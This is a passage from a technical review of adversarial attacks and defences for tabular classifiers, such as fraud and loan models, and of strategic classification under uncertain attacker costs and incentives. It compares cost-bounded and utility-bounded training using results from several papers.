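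This matters more for utility-bounded training. If the margin is zero, a 2,000-dollar payment gets a relaxed set ten times as wide as a 200-dollar payment does. But the real fraudster has the same options for both, since 20.30 dollars buys everything on the list. Unless the software caps the entries, part of the extra protection for large payments guards against inputs that can't exist.

The projection pseudocode in the paper omits the factor of one half. Taken literally, it would double the price of a card in training. An attacker with 10 dollars could then get only a quarter of the way to another card, and one with 30 dollars only three-quarters. The real attack at 30 dollars would lie outside the training set, so the inclusion rule would no longer apply. The omission may be only a misprint, since the pseudocode conflicts with the paper's own cost formula.

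*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) later replaced this relaxation with a tighter one. The entries of each field must be zero or more and add up to 1, which rules out a card that is fully two types at once, but half a card still costs 10 dollars. The method returns to the allowed set by alternating between two projections, one that makes the fields valid again and one that restores the budget.

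The follow-up also gives each value its own price. The 2022 relaxation prices every change to a feature at the price of the cheapest one, but the price of an email address varies widely by domain. By the 2023 estimates, a yahoo.com address costs 0.12 dollars and an earthlink.net address costs 50, because it requires buying an internet service. Some domains no longer accept new users at any price. A customer with an address at one of those domains is probably honest, but a model trained as if anyone could get one for a few cents can't make use of that clue.

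The defender and attacker thus use different algorithms even when they agree on the goal, the prices and the budget. The defender trains on examples found by taking gradient steps through mixtures of categories, while the attacker searches among real payments. This is similar to training a malware detector on PGD, except that the relaxed set here is meant to contain every real attack. It remains uncertain whether 20 steps of PGD find the worst points in that set, and how much training on the impossible points lowers clean accuracy.

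### Where the prices and gains come from

Kireev and colleagues built price lists for three datasets: the card payments, TwitterBot (about 3,400 accounts belonging to people or bots), and HomeCredit (about 300,000 loan applications).

| Dataset and gain | Change | Assumed price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS: amount of the payment | Device type | 0.10 |
| | Email domain | 0.20 |
| | Card type | 20 |
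| TwitterBot: number of followers | Likes or retweets per tweet | 0.025 |
| | Tweets or replies by the user | 2 |
| HomeCredit: amount of the loan | Weekday or hour of application, email | 0.10 |
| | Income | 1 per extra dollar |
| | Phone details | 10 |
| | Car or home ownership, occupation | 100 |
| | Education, family status, children | 1,000 |
| | External credit score | 10,000 per step |

The last row shows how the method handles prices that aren't proportional to the change. In credit piggybacking, a person with a good score shares a credit account with someone else for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal halves the distance between the buyer's score and the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. If C is the price of one deal, raising a score from x to x′ costs

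$$C\,\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Encoding the score as log₂(1 − x) makes this cost proportional to the distance moved, so the same projection works. The paper acknowledges that this model is not fully realistic, since only the credit agencies know how they compute their scores.

The gains are simplified too. For TwitterBot, subtracting dollars from followers means valuing each follower at one dollar. For HomeCredit, counting the whole loan as gain is accurate for an applicant who repays nothing, but overstates the gain of one who repays part of it before defaulting.

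The framework also assumes that costs add up across features, but a fraudster who buys several things together may pay less than they would cost separately. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, notes that stolen-card listings often include the owner's name, address and email, so one purchase might change several fields at once. Some purchases, such as software that fakes the device type, can also be reused for later payments.

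Another assumption is that the gain is fixed, so the fraudster can't change the amount of the payment. Kireev and colleagues relaxed this in a separate experiment, where raising the amount by a dollar cost a dollar. Such a change adds equally to the gain and the cost, so the attacker can alter the input without losing profit. Success rates against undefended models hardly changed. The same can't be assumed for the defences, because they train with budgets calculated from the original amount.

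Like Lowd and Meek's cost function, the framework assigns no cost to the attacker's queries to the model, though the search may need thousands of them. It counts only the changes in the version that gets through.

The card example depends most on the price of a card. Doubling the price of a new email address would hardly matter, since every budget in the experiments would still cover it. The 20-dollar card price came from US-based dark-web marketplaces when the paper was written. In May 2025, researchers for NordVPN, which sells privacy software, collected 50,705 records of cards for sale, and IT-Online reports a worldwide average price of about 8 dollars. American cards may well cost more than the average. But at 8 dollars, all three changes would cost 8.30, so the fraudster with a budget of 10 dollars, who could never buy a card in the original example, could make them all.

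## 2022 to 2026: cost-bounded and utility-bounded defences tested against each other's attacker

Kireev and colleagues trained networks on card payments (IEEECIS) and loan applications (HomeCredit) against either cost-bounded or utility-bounded attackers, then tested every network against both. Attacker and defender used the same price list, so the training and test attacks could differ only in the attacker's goal or in how much the attacker would spend.

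### Two yardsticks

Hardening is pointless if the result is no more robust than an ordinary network, so one yardstick is a TabNet network with no defence. The other is a network that never sees the features an attacker can change, because the researchers set them all to zero in training and in use. Nobody can fool this masked network with the changes on the price list, so a hardened network is worth having only if it is more accurate than the masked one. The accuracies in per cent were:

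| | TwitterBot | Card payments | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 77.5 | 75.5 | 68.0 |
| Masked network | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Guessing | 56.6 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

On TwitterBot, masking lowers performance by only 0.2 points. No hardened network could do much better, so Kireev and colleagues left the dataset out of the defence experiments. Any defender can run this check before trying adversarial training. When the loss is this small, masking is safer and takes less compute.

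A fraudster can change only three features of a card payment, and masking them lowers performance by seven points. Loan applicants can change 28 of the 33 features the network uses, and masking those removes more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. A partial defence could therefore preserve much more performance on loans than on card payments.

Boosted decision trees were more accurate than either baseline. In the same paper, they classified 83% of the card payments correctly, compared with 77% for TabNet. The training method needs gradients, so it can't harden the trees, and a bank that switched from trees to a neural network would lose about six percentage points of accuracy before any hardening. The trees also needed a defence, since fraudsters who attacked only when it was profitable made up to about 200 dollars per attack against both models.

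A cost-bounded fraudster could get nearly every card payment past an undefended TabNet, at an average profit of 125 dollars. On the loans, the average profit was 400,000 to 600,000 dollars, because the framework counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain.

### Defences that assume the right goal

Cost-bounded training worked against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets. Attackers made substantial profits only when they spent more than the budget the defender had trained for. The inclusion rule predicts this, and the result suggests that training with PGD on mixtures of categories protects against a greedy search through real payments.

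The protection fails if the defender badly underestimates the attacker's budget. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a defender who trains against a 10-dollar budget and then meets an attacker with 1,000 dollars, who makes a high profit. On the loan price list, 10 dollars pays for changes to trivial details such as the hour of the application, or to one phone detail. With 1,000 dollars, an applicant can falsify ten of the thirteen features that cost 100 dollars each, such as occupation and home ownership.

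Most errors of this kind would do no harm on the card data, because a real fraudster can buy the same two changes with a budget of 1, 3 or 10 dollars.

A utility-bounded attacker who demands more profit has less to spend on each payment. Training for a margin τ therefore covers every attacker who wants at least τ. On the card data, fraudsters succeeded only when they would accept less profit than the defender had assumed.

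In the loan results, however, networks trained for margins below 500,000 dollars did not completely stop applicants who wanted more than the training margin, even though the trained set included all of those applicants' options. Training had evidently not brought the networks' worst-case loss low enough for the inclusion rule to protect them.

Training for very demanding attackers worked surprisingly well. With a margin of a million dollars, the training attack alters only applications for more than a million. Yet training on it cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. The network probably learned from the largest loans to rely less on details that are easy to falsify, and applied this to smaller loans.

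### Defences that assume the wrong goal

Kireev and colleagues expect defenders to get the attacker's goal wrong in practice, since they may know nothing about it beforehand. The results of all four pairings were roughly these:

| Trained against | Attacked by | Card payments | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-bounded | Cost-bounded | Protects up to the trained budget | Protects up to the trained budget |
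| Utility-bounded | Utility-bounded | Protects down to the trained margin | Mostly protects, with some gaps |
| Utility-bounded | Cost-bounded | Helps, more so with smaller margins | Helps considerably, even with large margins |
| Cost-bounded | Utility-bounded | Helps, more so with larger budgets | Hardly helps, and one network did worse |

The price lists explain much of this pattern. Utility-bounded training covers a cost-bounded attacker on any payment or loan worth at least the margin plus the most the attacker can usefully spend. All three changes to a card payment cost 20.30 dollars, so training with a margin of 50 dollars covers payments of 70.30 dollars or more. A smaller margin covers more payments. On the loans, the richest cost-bounded attacker had 10,000 dollars, which is small compared with the loans, so training with a margin of 300,000 covers that attacker on every loan of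 310,000 or more.

In the reverse case, a cost-bounded defence with ε = 30 covers every fraudster on the card data, because 30 dollars buys everything on the list. Kireev and colleagues noted in their conference slides that this was the strongest cost-bounded defence. But it lowered accuracy so much that they recommend the masked network instead.

That result is odd because the training could in principle have matched the masked network's accuracy. A network that learned to ignore the three changeable features would be about 68.5% accurate and immune to every simulated attack. Training must have produced a worse network than that, perhaps because a 30-dollar budget in the relaxed space also allows many inputs that can't exist. The result counts more against this way of training at large budgets than against cost-bounded defence in general.

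The loans are different because no cost-bounded defence came close to covering what a utility-bounded attacker can spend. Suppose an applicant wants a loan of 500,000 dollars and a profit of at least 300,000. That leaves 200,000 to spend, 20 times the largest budget used in training. Falsifying every category on the list costs about 4,340 dollars, and the remaining money pays for more than 19 deals to raise a credit score.

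Kireev and colleagues conclude that cost-bounded training "is not effective against an adversary with a different objective". This is too broad, since cost-bounded training did help on the card data. In the loan experiment, the cost-bounded budgets were both uniform and far too small, so the effects of these two flaws can't be separated. The experiment did not include a defence trained with a uniform budget of 200,000 dollars. Such a defence would probably withstand most attacks but lose much of its accuracy, because the attacker simulated in training could falsify nearly everything on every application. Utility-bounded training can avoid part of that loss by leaving applications for smaller loans unaltered.

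The researchers also limited the greedy search to 100 iterations on a loan application, compared with 100,000 on a card payment. One hundred iterations may well be enough for 28 changeable features, but a longer search could find evasions that this one missed, and the networks would then be less robust than they appear.

### When average profit rises

Utility-bounded attackers had higher utility against one cost-bounded network, trained on loans with ε = 4,000, than against the undefended network. Hardening seems to have helped the attackers, but that conclusion may depend on how the paper defines their utility.

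Kireev and colleagues define adversarial utility as the average profit of successful attacks. An attack that fails doesn't count as zero. It drops out of the average altogether, so a defence can raise the number by blocking small attacks. Suppose 100 attacks succeed against an undefended model, 90 of them for a profit of 10 dollars and 10 for a profit of 200. Three possible defences then compare as follows:

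| Defence | Successful attacks | Total profit (dollars) | Average per success (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,900 | 29 |
| Blocks 80 small attacks | 20 | 2,100 | 105 |
| Blocks 5 large attacks | 95 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Blocks 80 small and 5 large attacks | 15 | 1,100 | 73 |

The second row has a higher average than the first, though the attackers make 800 dollars less. The last row has the lowest total but still looks worse than no defence.

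This way of averaging also favours utility-bounded defences. They leave small payments unprotected by design, so many small attacks still succeed and lower the average. A cost-bounded defence protects small payments too, and each one it saves raises the average. The bias is greatest when the attacker accepts small profits, because an attacker who wants at least 50 dollars never makes the 10-dollar attacks.

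Multiplying the average by the success rate removes the problem:

$$\text{profit per attempt}=\text{success rate}\times\text{average profit per success}$$

This gives 29, 21, 19 and 11 dollars for the four rows of the table. Kireev and colleagues plot success rates and average profits separately and don't combine them. Their main favourable result holds whether or not the two are multiplied, because utility-bounded training lowered both against utility-bounded attackers.

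The written results don't settle the question for the network with ε = 4,000. The attacker gains the loan amount, which the defence can't alter, so a large rise in average profit means that the successful attacks cost less or, more likely, that they were on larger loans. The defence may have blocked attacks on small loans, as in the example, or attacks on large loans may have begun to succeed. The average also covers only the applications that the network classified correctly before the attack, and these may have been different for the hardened network.

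The paper's figures leave it unclear what Kireev and colleagues averaged. They report an average utility of 200,000 to 400,000 dollars for utility-bounded attacks on undefended loan models. Yet four of the six margins they list for these attacks are 400,000 or more, and an attacker who acts only for a profit of at least 600,000 can't average less than that over successful attacks. Either the reported range leaves out the larger margins, or they counted failed attacks as zero. In the second case, the number is already a profit per attempt, and the rise at ε = 4,000 would be real.

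A real rise is quite possible. Training with 4,000 dollars exposes the network to falsified occupations, addresses and family details, but the credit scores barely change. If one deal costs 10,000 dollars, the simulated attacker can move a score only from 0.50 to about 0.62. Training may therefore lead the network to rely more on the credit scores and less on the other details. An applicant who wants 500,000 dollars can spend 100,000 dollars on ten deals and raise the same score above 0.99. Training against a poor attacker would then have made the model depend on the feature that a rich attacker can buy. This is only a possible explanation, and testing it would require comparing how much each network relies on the credit scores.

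Averages over successful attacks also exclude fraud that the model misses without any attack. By this measure, attackers gain zero utility against the masked network, although it misclassifies 31.5% of the card payments. Some of those errors are presumably frauds that go through unaltered, at no cost to the fraudster. A bank comparing defences would want to include these losses and to count the full amount stolen, since the fraudster's spending on, for example, a new email address doesn't reduce the bank's loss.

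### When the fraudster can change the amount

Kireev and colleagues also tested the hardened networks against the fraudster who can raise the amount of a payment, where each added dollar costs the fraudster one dollar.

Cost-bounded training gave much the same results as before. Utility-bounded training still made every network more robust than the undefended one, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection. Some networks trained for large margins resisted attacks better than networks trained for small ones, although large margins should give weaker protection.

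Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the training, which still assumed a constant gain. That assumption can be far off. With a margin of zero, for example, the training attacker can spend up to 60 dollars on a 60-dollar payment. A real fraudster could raise the amount to 560 dollars and change the email address, for a total cost of 500.20 dollars. The profit is 59.80 dollars, the same as for changing the email address alone, but the cost is more than eight times the training budget. Since the fraudster can raise the amount without losing profit, no margin gives a budget that covers all such changes. A network trained on a larger set of attacks is not guaranteed to do better against an attack outside that set. Chance differences between training runs could also produce some reversals.

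The test probably favoured the defender. A fraudster who pays with someone else's card doesn't usually lose a dollar by charging a dollar more. If raising the amount cost nothing, it would increase the fraudster's profit as well as change the detector's input, and a defence that calculates its budgets from the original amount would underestimate the attacker by even more.

### Accuracy for the same protection

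A defence can always gain robustness by giving up accuracy, so the fairest comparison is between networks of equal accuracy. At equal accuracy, utility-bounded training was consistently better against utility-bounded attackers. Against cost-bounded attackers, cost-bounded training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and robustness when the attacker's budget was small, and utility-bounded training did when the budget was largest.

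This makes sense for small budgets. If the fraudster can spend only 10 dollars, a cost-bounded defence can train on the cheap changes and still use the card type as evidence, at least in part. A utility-bounded defence also prepares for new cards on every payment large enough to justify one, which lowers its accuracy without helping against this fraudster. At large budgets, both defences must handle changes to every feature, and the utility-bounded one loses less accuracy because it ignores payments that aren't worth attacking.

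Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal. Their results support this for attackers who care about money and have plenty of it. The recommendation is weaker for attackers with little money and for those who can alter their own gain. It also rests on two datasets, one type of network and partly invented prices, and the attacker always paid what the defender expected. Kireev and colleagues say more work is needed on cases where the defender's model of costs and gains is wrong.

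Other work on card fraud suggests that hardening a model need not greatly reduce its performance. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), a workshop paper, reports that its method prevents performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduces performance by less than 7% when nobody attacks. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above, but they suggest a better trade-off than the network with ε = 30 offered.

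### What tabular robustness tests measure

Most later research on tabular attacks has concentrated on whether an altered row could exist, with less attention to whether the alteration would pay. In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues examine eight practical considerations for an attack:

- how often it succeeds
- how much computation and how many queries it needs
- whether it transfers to other models
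- whether the altered row obeys the rules of the domain
- whether the row keeps its meaning
- whether it looks plausible to an expert
- whether the researchers tested it against defended models
- whether the dataset suits the purpose

The attacker's costs and gains are not separate items. Cost enters indirectly, for instance when a feature counts as unchangeable because changing it would be too expensive. The same change must then be classed as either possible or impossible for all loans, even though it might be worth making for a large loan but not a small one.

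The leading attack in this line of work is the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). It begins with a version of PGD that adds a penalty to the loss when a row breaks a rule, such as the rule that a total must match its parts, and repairs the row after each step. If this fails, CAA runs MOEVA, a slower genetic search for changes that fool the model, stay small and obey the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) tested CAA on four datasets and five kinds of network, with and without adversarial training. CAA was more effective than all the other attacks in the comparison and up to five times more efficient.

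*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark built on CAA, applies the attack to more than 200 models in five settings from finance, healthcare and security, and includes seven defences adapted from image research. This is far broader than the cost-and-utility experiments, which used two datasets and a single network. However, CAA again limits the attacker by the size of the change, ignoring both what the change costs and what the loan is worth.

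Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, applied CAA to tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. To classify a loan application, such a model takes as input the application and a set of labelled examples, called the context. Its weights don't change, so a user can apply it to a new dataset without training.

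These foundation models were fragile. On LCLD, a set of credit applications, CAA reduced the accuracy of two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, to 8.5% and 10.2%, while STG, the most robust conventional network, stayed at 52.6%. Because foundation models need little data, an attacker can also use one as a stand-in for a bank's model, search for evasions on it and try them on the real model.

Ordinary adversarial training of the weights did not help the foundation models much. Djilani and colleagues had more success with adversarial in-context learning, which gradually replaces the examples in the context with attacked versions without changing the weights. On LCLD this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG, an older kind of network, reached 81.5%, so a bank worried about evasion would still do better with that.

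Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker a distance budget of 0.5 and the defender one of 0.3, because real attackers may have at least as much room as the defender assumes. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that in every result the attacker could make larger changes than the defence was trained on. The figures therefore don't show how much of the remaining weakness comes from this gap and how much from the defence itself.

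Their accuracy under attack also covers only the class they call positive, so a model that labelled every row positive would score 100%. The measure is reasonable when an attack runs in only one direction, but it needs to be reported alongside the error rate on the other class.

Some researchers use "cost" to mean something other than money. Djilani and colleagues describe CaFA, a "cost-aware" attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues that alters fewer features, and by smaller amounts, than earlier attacks. This may well make an attack cheaper, but it doesn't have to. In the card example, changing both the device and the email address costs 30 cents, while changing only the card costs 20 dollars.

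*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that attacks a model with several methods and condenses the results into one robustness score. The score combines how often attacks force a chosen wrong answer, how often they change the answer at all, and how much accuracy the model loses. The first two count less when an attack has to move a row implausibly far.

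AURORA uses the data to set a limit on how far an attack can plausibly move a row. Each categorical feature adds 2 to the limit, the distance covered by one switch of category in one-hot encoding, and each numeric feature adds the size of its median value. Attacks within the limit get full weight. Beyond it, the weight falls steadily, to 55% at 1.5 times the limit and 10% at twice the limit. Rows that break the encoding, such as one that gives a card two types at once, can incur an additional penalty.

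This is clearly better than counting impossible rows as successful attacks. But AURORA can discount an attack as implausible because it raises a payment far above the usual amount, even though that attack may earn a fraudster the most.

Success rates have the same limitation wherever some attacks are worth more than others. In the earlier example, 10% of attacks succeed against a detector that stops the 90 small ones and misses the 10 large ones, and 90% succeed against a detector that does the reverse. The first detector looks far safer, but fraudsters make 2,000 dollars against it and only 900 dollars against the second.

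## 2023 to 2025: errors about the attacker's costs and incentives

In the loan and card experiments, attacker and defender used the same prices, but a real defender has to guess them. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) worked out how much a wrong guess can matter for a linear classifier that its owner can deploy only once. They studied strategic classification, where everyone wants a positive decision, whether or not they are qualified.

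The cost of moving from x to x′ is

$$c(x,x')=\phi\big(\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|\big)$$

where φ is any non-decreasing function. The cost matrix Σ sets the relative prices of the features, and larger entries on its diagonal make a feature more expensive to change. If u\* is the largest value of the norm for which a positive decision is still worth the cost, then the most that anyone can raise their score is

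$$\text{reach}=u_*\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\beta\|_*$$

where β holds the classifier's weights and ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. This is the earlier formula for the worst attack on a linear classifier, with each weight first divided by the price of moving its feature.

A defender who knows the reach can raise the threshold by exactly that amount, so that everyone gets the decision they would have got if nobody had moved. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same with or without strategic changes. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) start from this result in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* and show that a system can sometimes do even better by publishing several possible classifiers and keeping secret which one it will use.

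### Any error can be fatal on some population

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's first theorem takes any two cost functions with different matrices and any share α between 0 and one half. Call the one that gives people the longer reach the cheap one. There is then a population, with a share α of qualified people, for which:

- each cost function has a classifier that makes no errors
- every classifier that is perfect under the cheap costs has an error rate of α under the expensive ones
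- every classifier that is perfect under the expensive costs has an error rate of 1 − α under the cheap ones.

The last clause of the published theorem has a misprint that puts the perfect result and the error rate of 1 − α under the same cost function. The version above follows the proof in the appendix.

Suppose every qualified applicant has a score of 1 and every unqualified applicant has a score of −1. If applicants can raise their scores by up to 10, a threshold of 10 separates the two groups perfectly, because the qualified can reach 11 and the unqualified only 9. But if they can actually raise them by only 7, the qualified can reach only 8 and the classifier rejects them all. A defender who expects a maximum increase of 7 would set the threshold at 7. If the real maximum is 10, everyone can pass, and if 99% of applicants are unqualified, the error rate is 99%.

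In the proof, the two groups have to be closer together than the defender's error in the reach, so a smaller error needs a more tightly packed population. With scores of 5 and −5, a threshold of 10 would work for both reaches. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but cost estimates can still be useful on a particular one.

### Two bell curves

The second theorem uses a more ordinary population. The qualified and unqualified groups are equally large, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their means lie at μ and −μ, each at a distance m from the midpoint. If the defender uses the matrix Σ̂ when the true one is Σ, the threshold is off by a distance

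$$\Delta=\frac{u_*\,\big|\,\|\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu\|_*-\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu\|_*\big|}{m}$$

and the error rate rises by

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{m-\Delta}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{m+\Delta}{\sigma}\Big)\Big]$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With m = 3σ, a defender who knows the costs makes errors on 0.13% of people. Wrong costs add the following:

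| Error Δ | Added errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.2 |
| 1σ | 1.0 |
| 2σ | 7.8 |
| 3σ | 24.9 |
| 4σ | 41.9 |

At 3σ the threshold sits on the mean of one group, so the classifier gets half of that group wrong.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that a slightly incorrect cost can be very damaging even here, although an error of half a standard deviation hardly matters in the table. A small error in a price can produce a large error in how far an attacker can move a feature, because that distance depends on the inverse of the price. An error of ten cents therefore matters more when the price is low. Someone willing to spend 20 dollars can move a feature by 2 units at 10 dollars a unit and by 1.98 units at 10.10 dollars, but by 100 units at 20 cents and 200 units at 10 cents. Errors also add up across features, and in the examples that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot, the added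 error approaches 50 points as the number of features grows.

Features that cost little to change did not cause this problem in the card-fraud example because a fraudster can switch the email domain only once, whereas the features in this model are continuous and have no upper limit. Errors in the costs of different features can also cancel out, because only the total reach affects a given classifier.

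### Are cautious cost estimates safe?

Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that deliberately low estimates of those costs can still fail. The claims are compatible because they concern the actions of different people.

Only the attacker adapts in the fraud model, but in strategic classification qualified people do too, and this can correct the classifier's errors. For example, a qualified applicant just below the threshold may make the extra effort and get in. A defender who overestimates how far people can adapt sets a high threshold and expects qualified people to meet it, so the classifier rejects those who can't.

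The bell curves show the difference in numbers. Let σ = 1, with the two means at 3 and −3, and let the defender choose the best threshold for the assumed reach:

| Who moves | Assumed reach | True reach | Error expected (%) | Actual error (%) | Error if the defender had known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unqualified | 4 | 2 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Only the unqualified | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 26.1 | 15.9 |
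| Everyone | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

When only the unqualified move, the cautious defender loses nearly six points of accuracy, but the actual error stays below the expected 15.9%. This is the protection Kireev and colleagues have in mind, and it follows from the inclusion rule. When everyone moves, the cautious defender expects an error of 0.1% but gets 7.9%, the same as with an incautious guess. The inclusion rule doesn't apply here because this defender, like Dalvi's spam filter of 2004, has prepared for a single predicted response.

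A low estimate of the attacker's costs is safe for card payments if honest customers don't adjust their payments to avoid being flagged as fraud. It is less safe for loans or school admissions, where good applicants also polish their applications. A lender could restore the guarantee by assuming that bad applicants have a reach of 4 and good ones can't move, but the guaranteed error would then be 15.9% again.

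### Training for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to choose a set C of plausible cost functions and minimise the loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \max_{c\in C}\ R_c(\beta)$$

where R_c is the average loss when people respond according to cost c. If everyone moves and the reach is somewhere between 2 and 4, the best threshold in the example is 3. The error is then at most 1.1%, compared with 7.9% for a defender who bets on the wrong end of the range. In one dimension this amounts to guessing the middle. With several features, the method can also shift weight away from those whose prices are most uncertain.

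The defender gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of a diagonal cost matrix. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Find the cost in C that gives the current classifier its highest loss. Costs affect the loss only through the reach, so this is a search over a single number. The loss is made up of straight segments as the reach varies, so it's enough to check the points where they meet.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that cost and take one step downhill.

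Because the first step finds the exact worst case, Danskin's theorem justifies the second step more firmly than it does in ordinary adversarial training. The theorem also needs a convex loss, but qualified people's moves make the loss non-convex. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld restore convexity by adding a penalty on the reach, whose weight must be at least the share of qualified people in the data.

After T steps, the worst-case loss exceeds the best possible for the penalised problem by at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so the classifier may do better than the guarantee. The work is purely theoretical, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true cost lies outside C. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would then decline gradually. Making C very wide does not solve this, because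 it slows training and makes the classifier prepare for costs that nobody faces.

A defender who can deploy more than once can also use earlier rounds to estimate which changes people can make. Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, do this with unlabelled data and show that it can lead to a nearly optimal classifier. But a classifier can also change the costs of manipulation in later rounds. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point to American colleges that made admission tests optional during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

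Their method considers next year's costs when choosing this year's classifier. It uses a set of possible future costs that depends on which classifier is chosen. In experiments partly based on admissions data, the method gave up some accuracy in the first year to gain more in the second. Part of the gain came from steering people towards costs that made gaming the system harder.

### Attackers who want particular errors

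An attacker who tampers with road signs may want cars to drive through a stop sign but have no interest in making one "no turning" sign look like another. Standard adversarial training defends against every wrong answer equally. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) kept the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 and changed only what the attacker wants.

They describe a goal by a table u(y, y′), which is 1 if the attacker gains when the network takes an image of class y for class y′, and 0 otherwise. The attacker picks the allowed change δ_u that maximises this gain. The defender chooses a set U of plausible goals, an *incentive uncertainty set*, and solves

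$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\ x+\delta_u,\ y)\big]$$

This is ordinary adversarial training if U contains every possible goal, and non-adversarial training if U contains only an attacker who gains nothing. Often one simulated attacker can stand in for the whole set. For example, an attacker who is satisfied by any switch between animals and vehicles can use every attack that suits someone who only wants dogs to look like trucks, so a network that withstands the first also withstands the second.

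CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. For ResNet18, a standard image network, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Trained against | No attack | Attacker wants the same category | Attacker wants the other category | Attacker wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Any error | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Same category only | 78.9 | 52.5 | not reported | 40.7 |
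| Other category only | 85.1 | not reported | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Training for a change of category gains 6 points against the attacker it assumes and more than 5 points on clean images, but loses 12 against an unrestricted attacker. If every image came from one of these two attackers, the narrower training would be better only if at least two-thirds came from the expected one. When most images are clean, the narrower training can make fewer errors overall even if all the attackers are unrestricted, as long as they alter less than about 30% of the images. That calculation counts all errors equally, which a defender may not want to do.

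Knowing that the attacker wants to stay within a category helps much less. It raises accuracy against that attacker by about 3 points and slightly lowers clean accuracy. Unrestricted attacks on these photographs already tend to turn animals into other animals, because those errors are the easiest to cause, so ruling out other errors removes little of the threat. Defenders therefore have the most to gain from learning an attacker's goal when that goal is hard to achieve.

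The number of errors the attacker's goal rules out also matters. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 categories, so an attacker who wants a change of category can still use about 95% of all wrong answers. Training against that attacker gave ResNet18 26.2% accuracy against such attacks, hardly more than the 25.6% from ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy still rose from 55.5% to 62.6%.

The road-sign results are harder to interpret because the two networks being compared used different batch sizes. Training ResNet18 against attackers who stay within one type of sign gave 64.9% accuracy against them, compared with 55.4% for ordinary adversarial training. It also did better against the unrestricted attacker, 61.7% to 53.9%, which is odd because the ordinary network had trained on that attacker. With the same batch size of 64, the narrower training scored 57.0% and 54.9%, so most of its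 advantage disappeared, and its clean accuracy was about three points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. It kept its advantage in the tests with a change of sign type, 78.4% to 73.0%.

Some attackers prefer certain classes to others. A seller on an online market may want a product to look more valuable than it is, but never less. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated such preferences with random rankings of the CIFAR-10 classes. Training for these attackers raised ResNet18's accuracy against them from 58.5% to 61.0%. As in strategic classification, these attackers can correct the network's errors. If the network undervalues an item, the seller's attempt to raise the valuation may move the item into the right class.

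### Hedging against the wrong goal

A defender who has a best guess about the attacker's goal can mix other goals into training. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested a version in which, for each batch of images, the simulated attacker has the expected goal with probability 1 − q and a randomly chosen other goal with probability q. Each goal assigns every class one target, so the attacker might, for example, want dogs classified as trucks.

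When the guess was right, hedging reduced the gain over ordinary adversarial training but didn't eliminate it, even at q = 0.8 against the hardest attacker. When the guess was wrong, a larger q raised accuracy against the worst other attacker. But that accuracy stayed below ordinary adversarial training's even at q = 1, where the network trains for the average over attackers rather than the worst one.

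A defender who is wrong about the attacker's exact targets may still know the attacker's general type. In the test with the easiest attacker, Ehrenberg and colleagues also considered such a defender, who knew that the attacker wanted a change of category. With q around 0.7, that defender did slightly better than one using ordinary adversarial training.

An attacker who knows about the narrower training can aim for the errors it leaves out. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with VGG, another image network. The network trained against changes of category was 23.8% accurate against an attacker who stayed within categories, compared with 46.4% for ordinary adversarial training. The network trained against errors within categories was 48.5% accurate against an attacker who changed the category, compared with 56.8% for ordinary adversarial training. So training on the goal that was harder to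 defend against carried over better to the easier one, which is a reason to include the hardest plausible goal when in doubt. A network with no adversarial training was at most 0.2% accurate in these tests.

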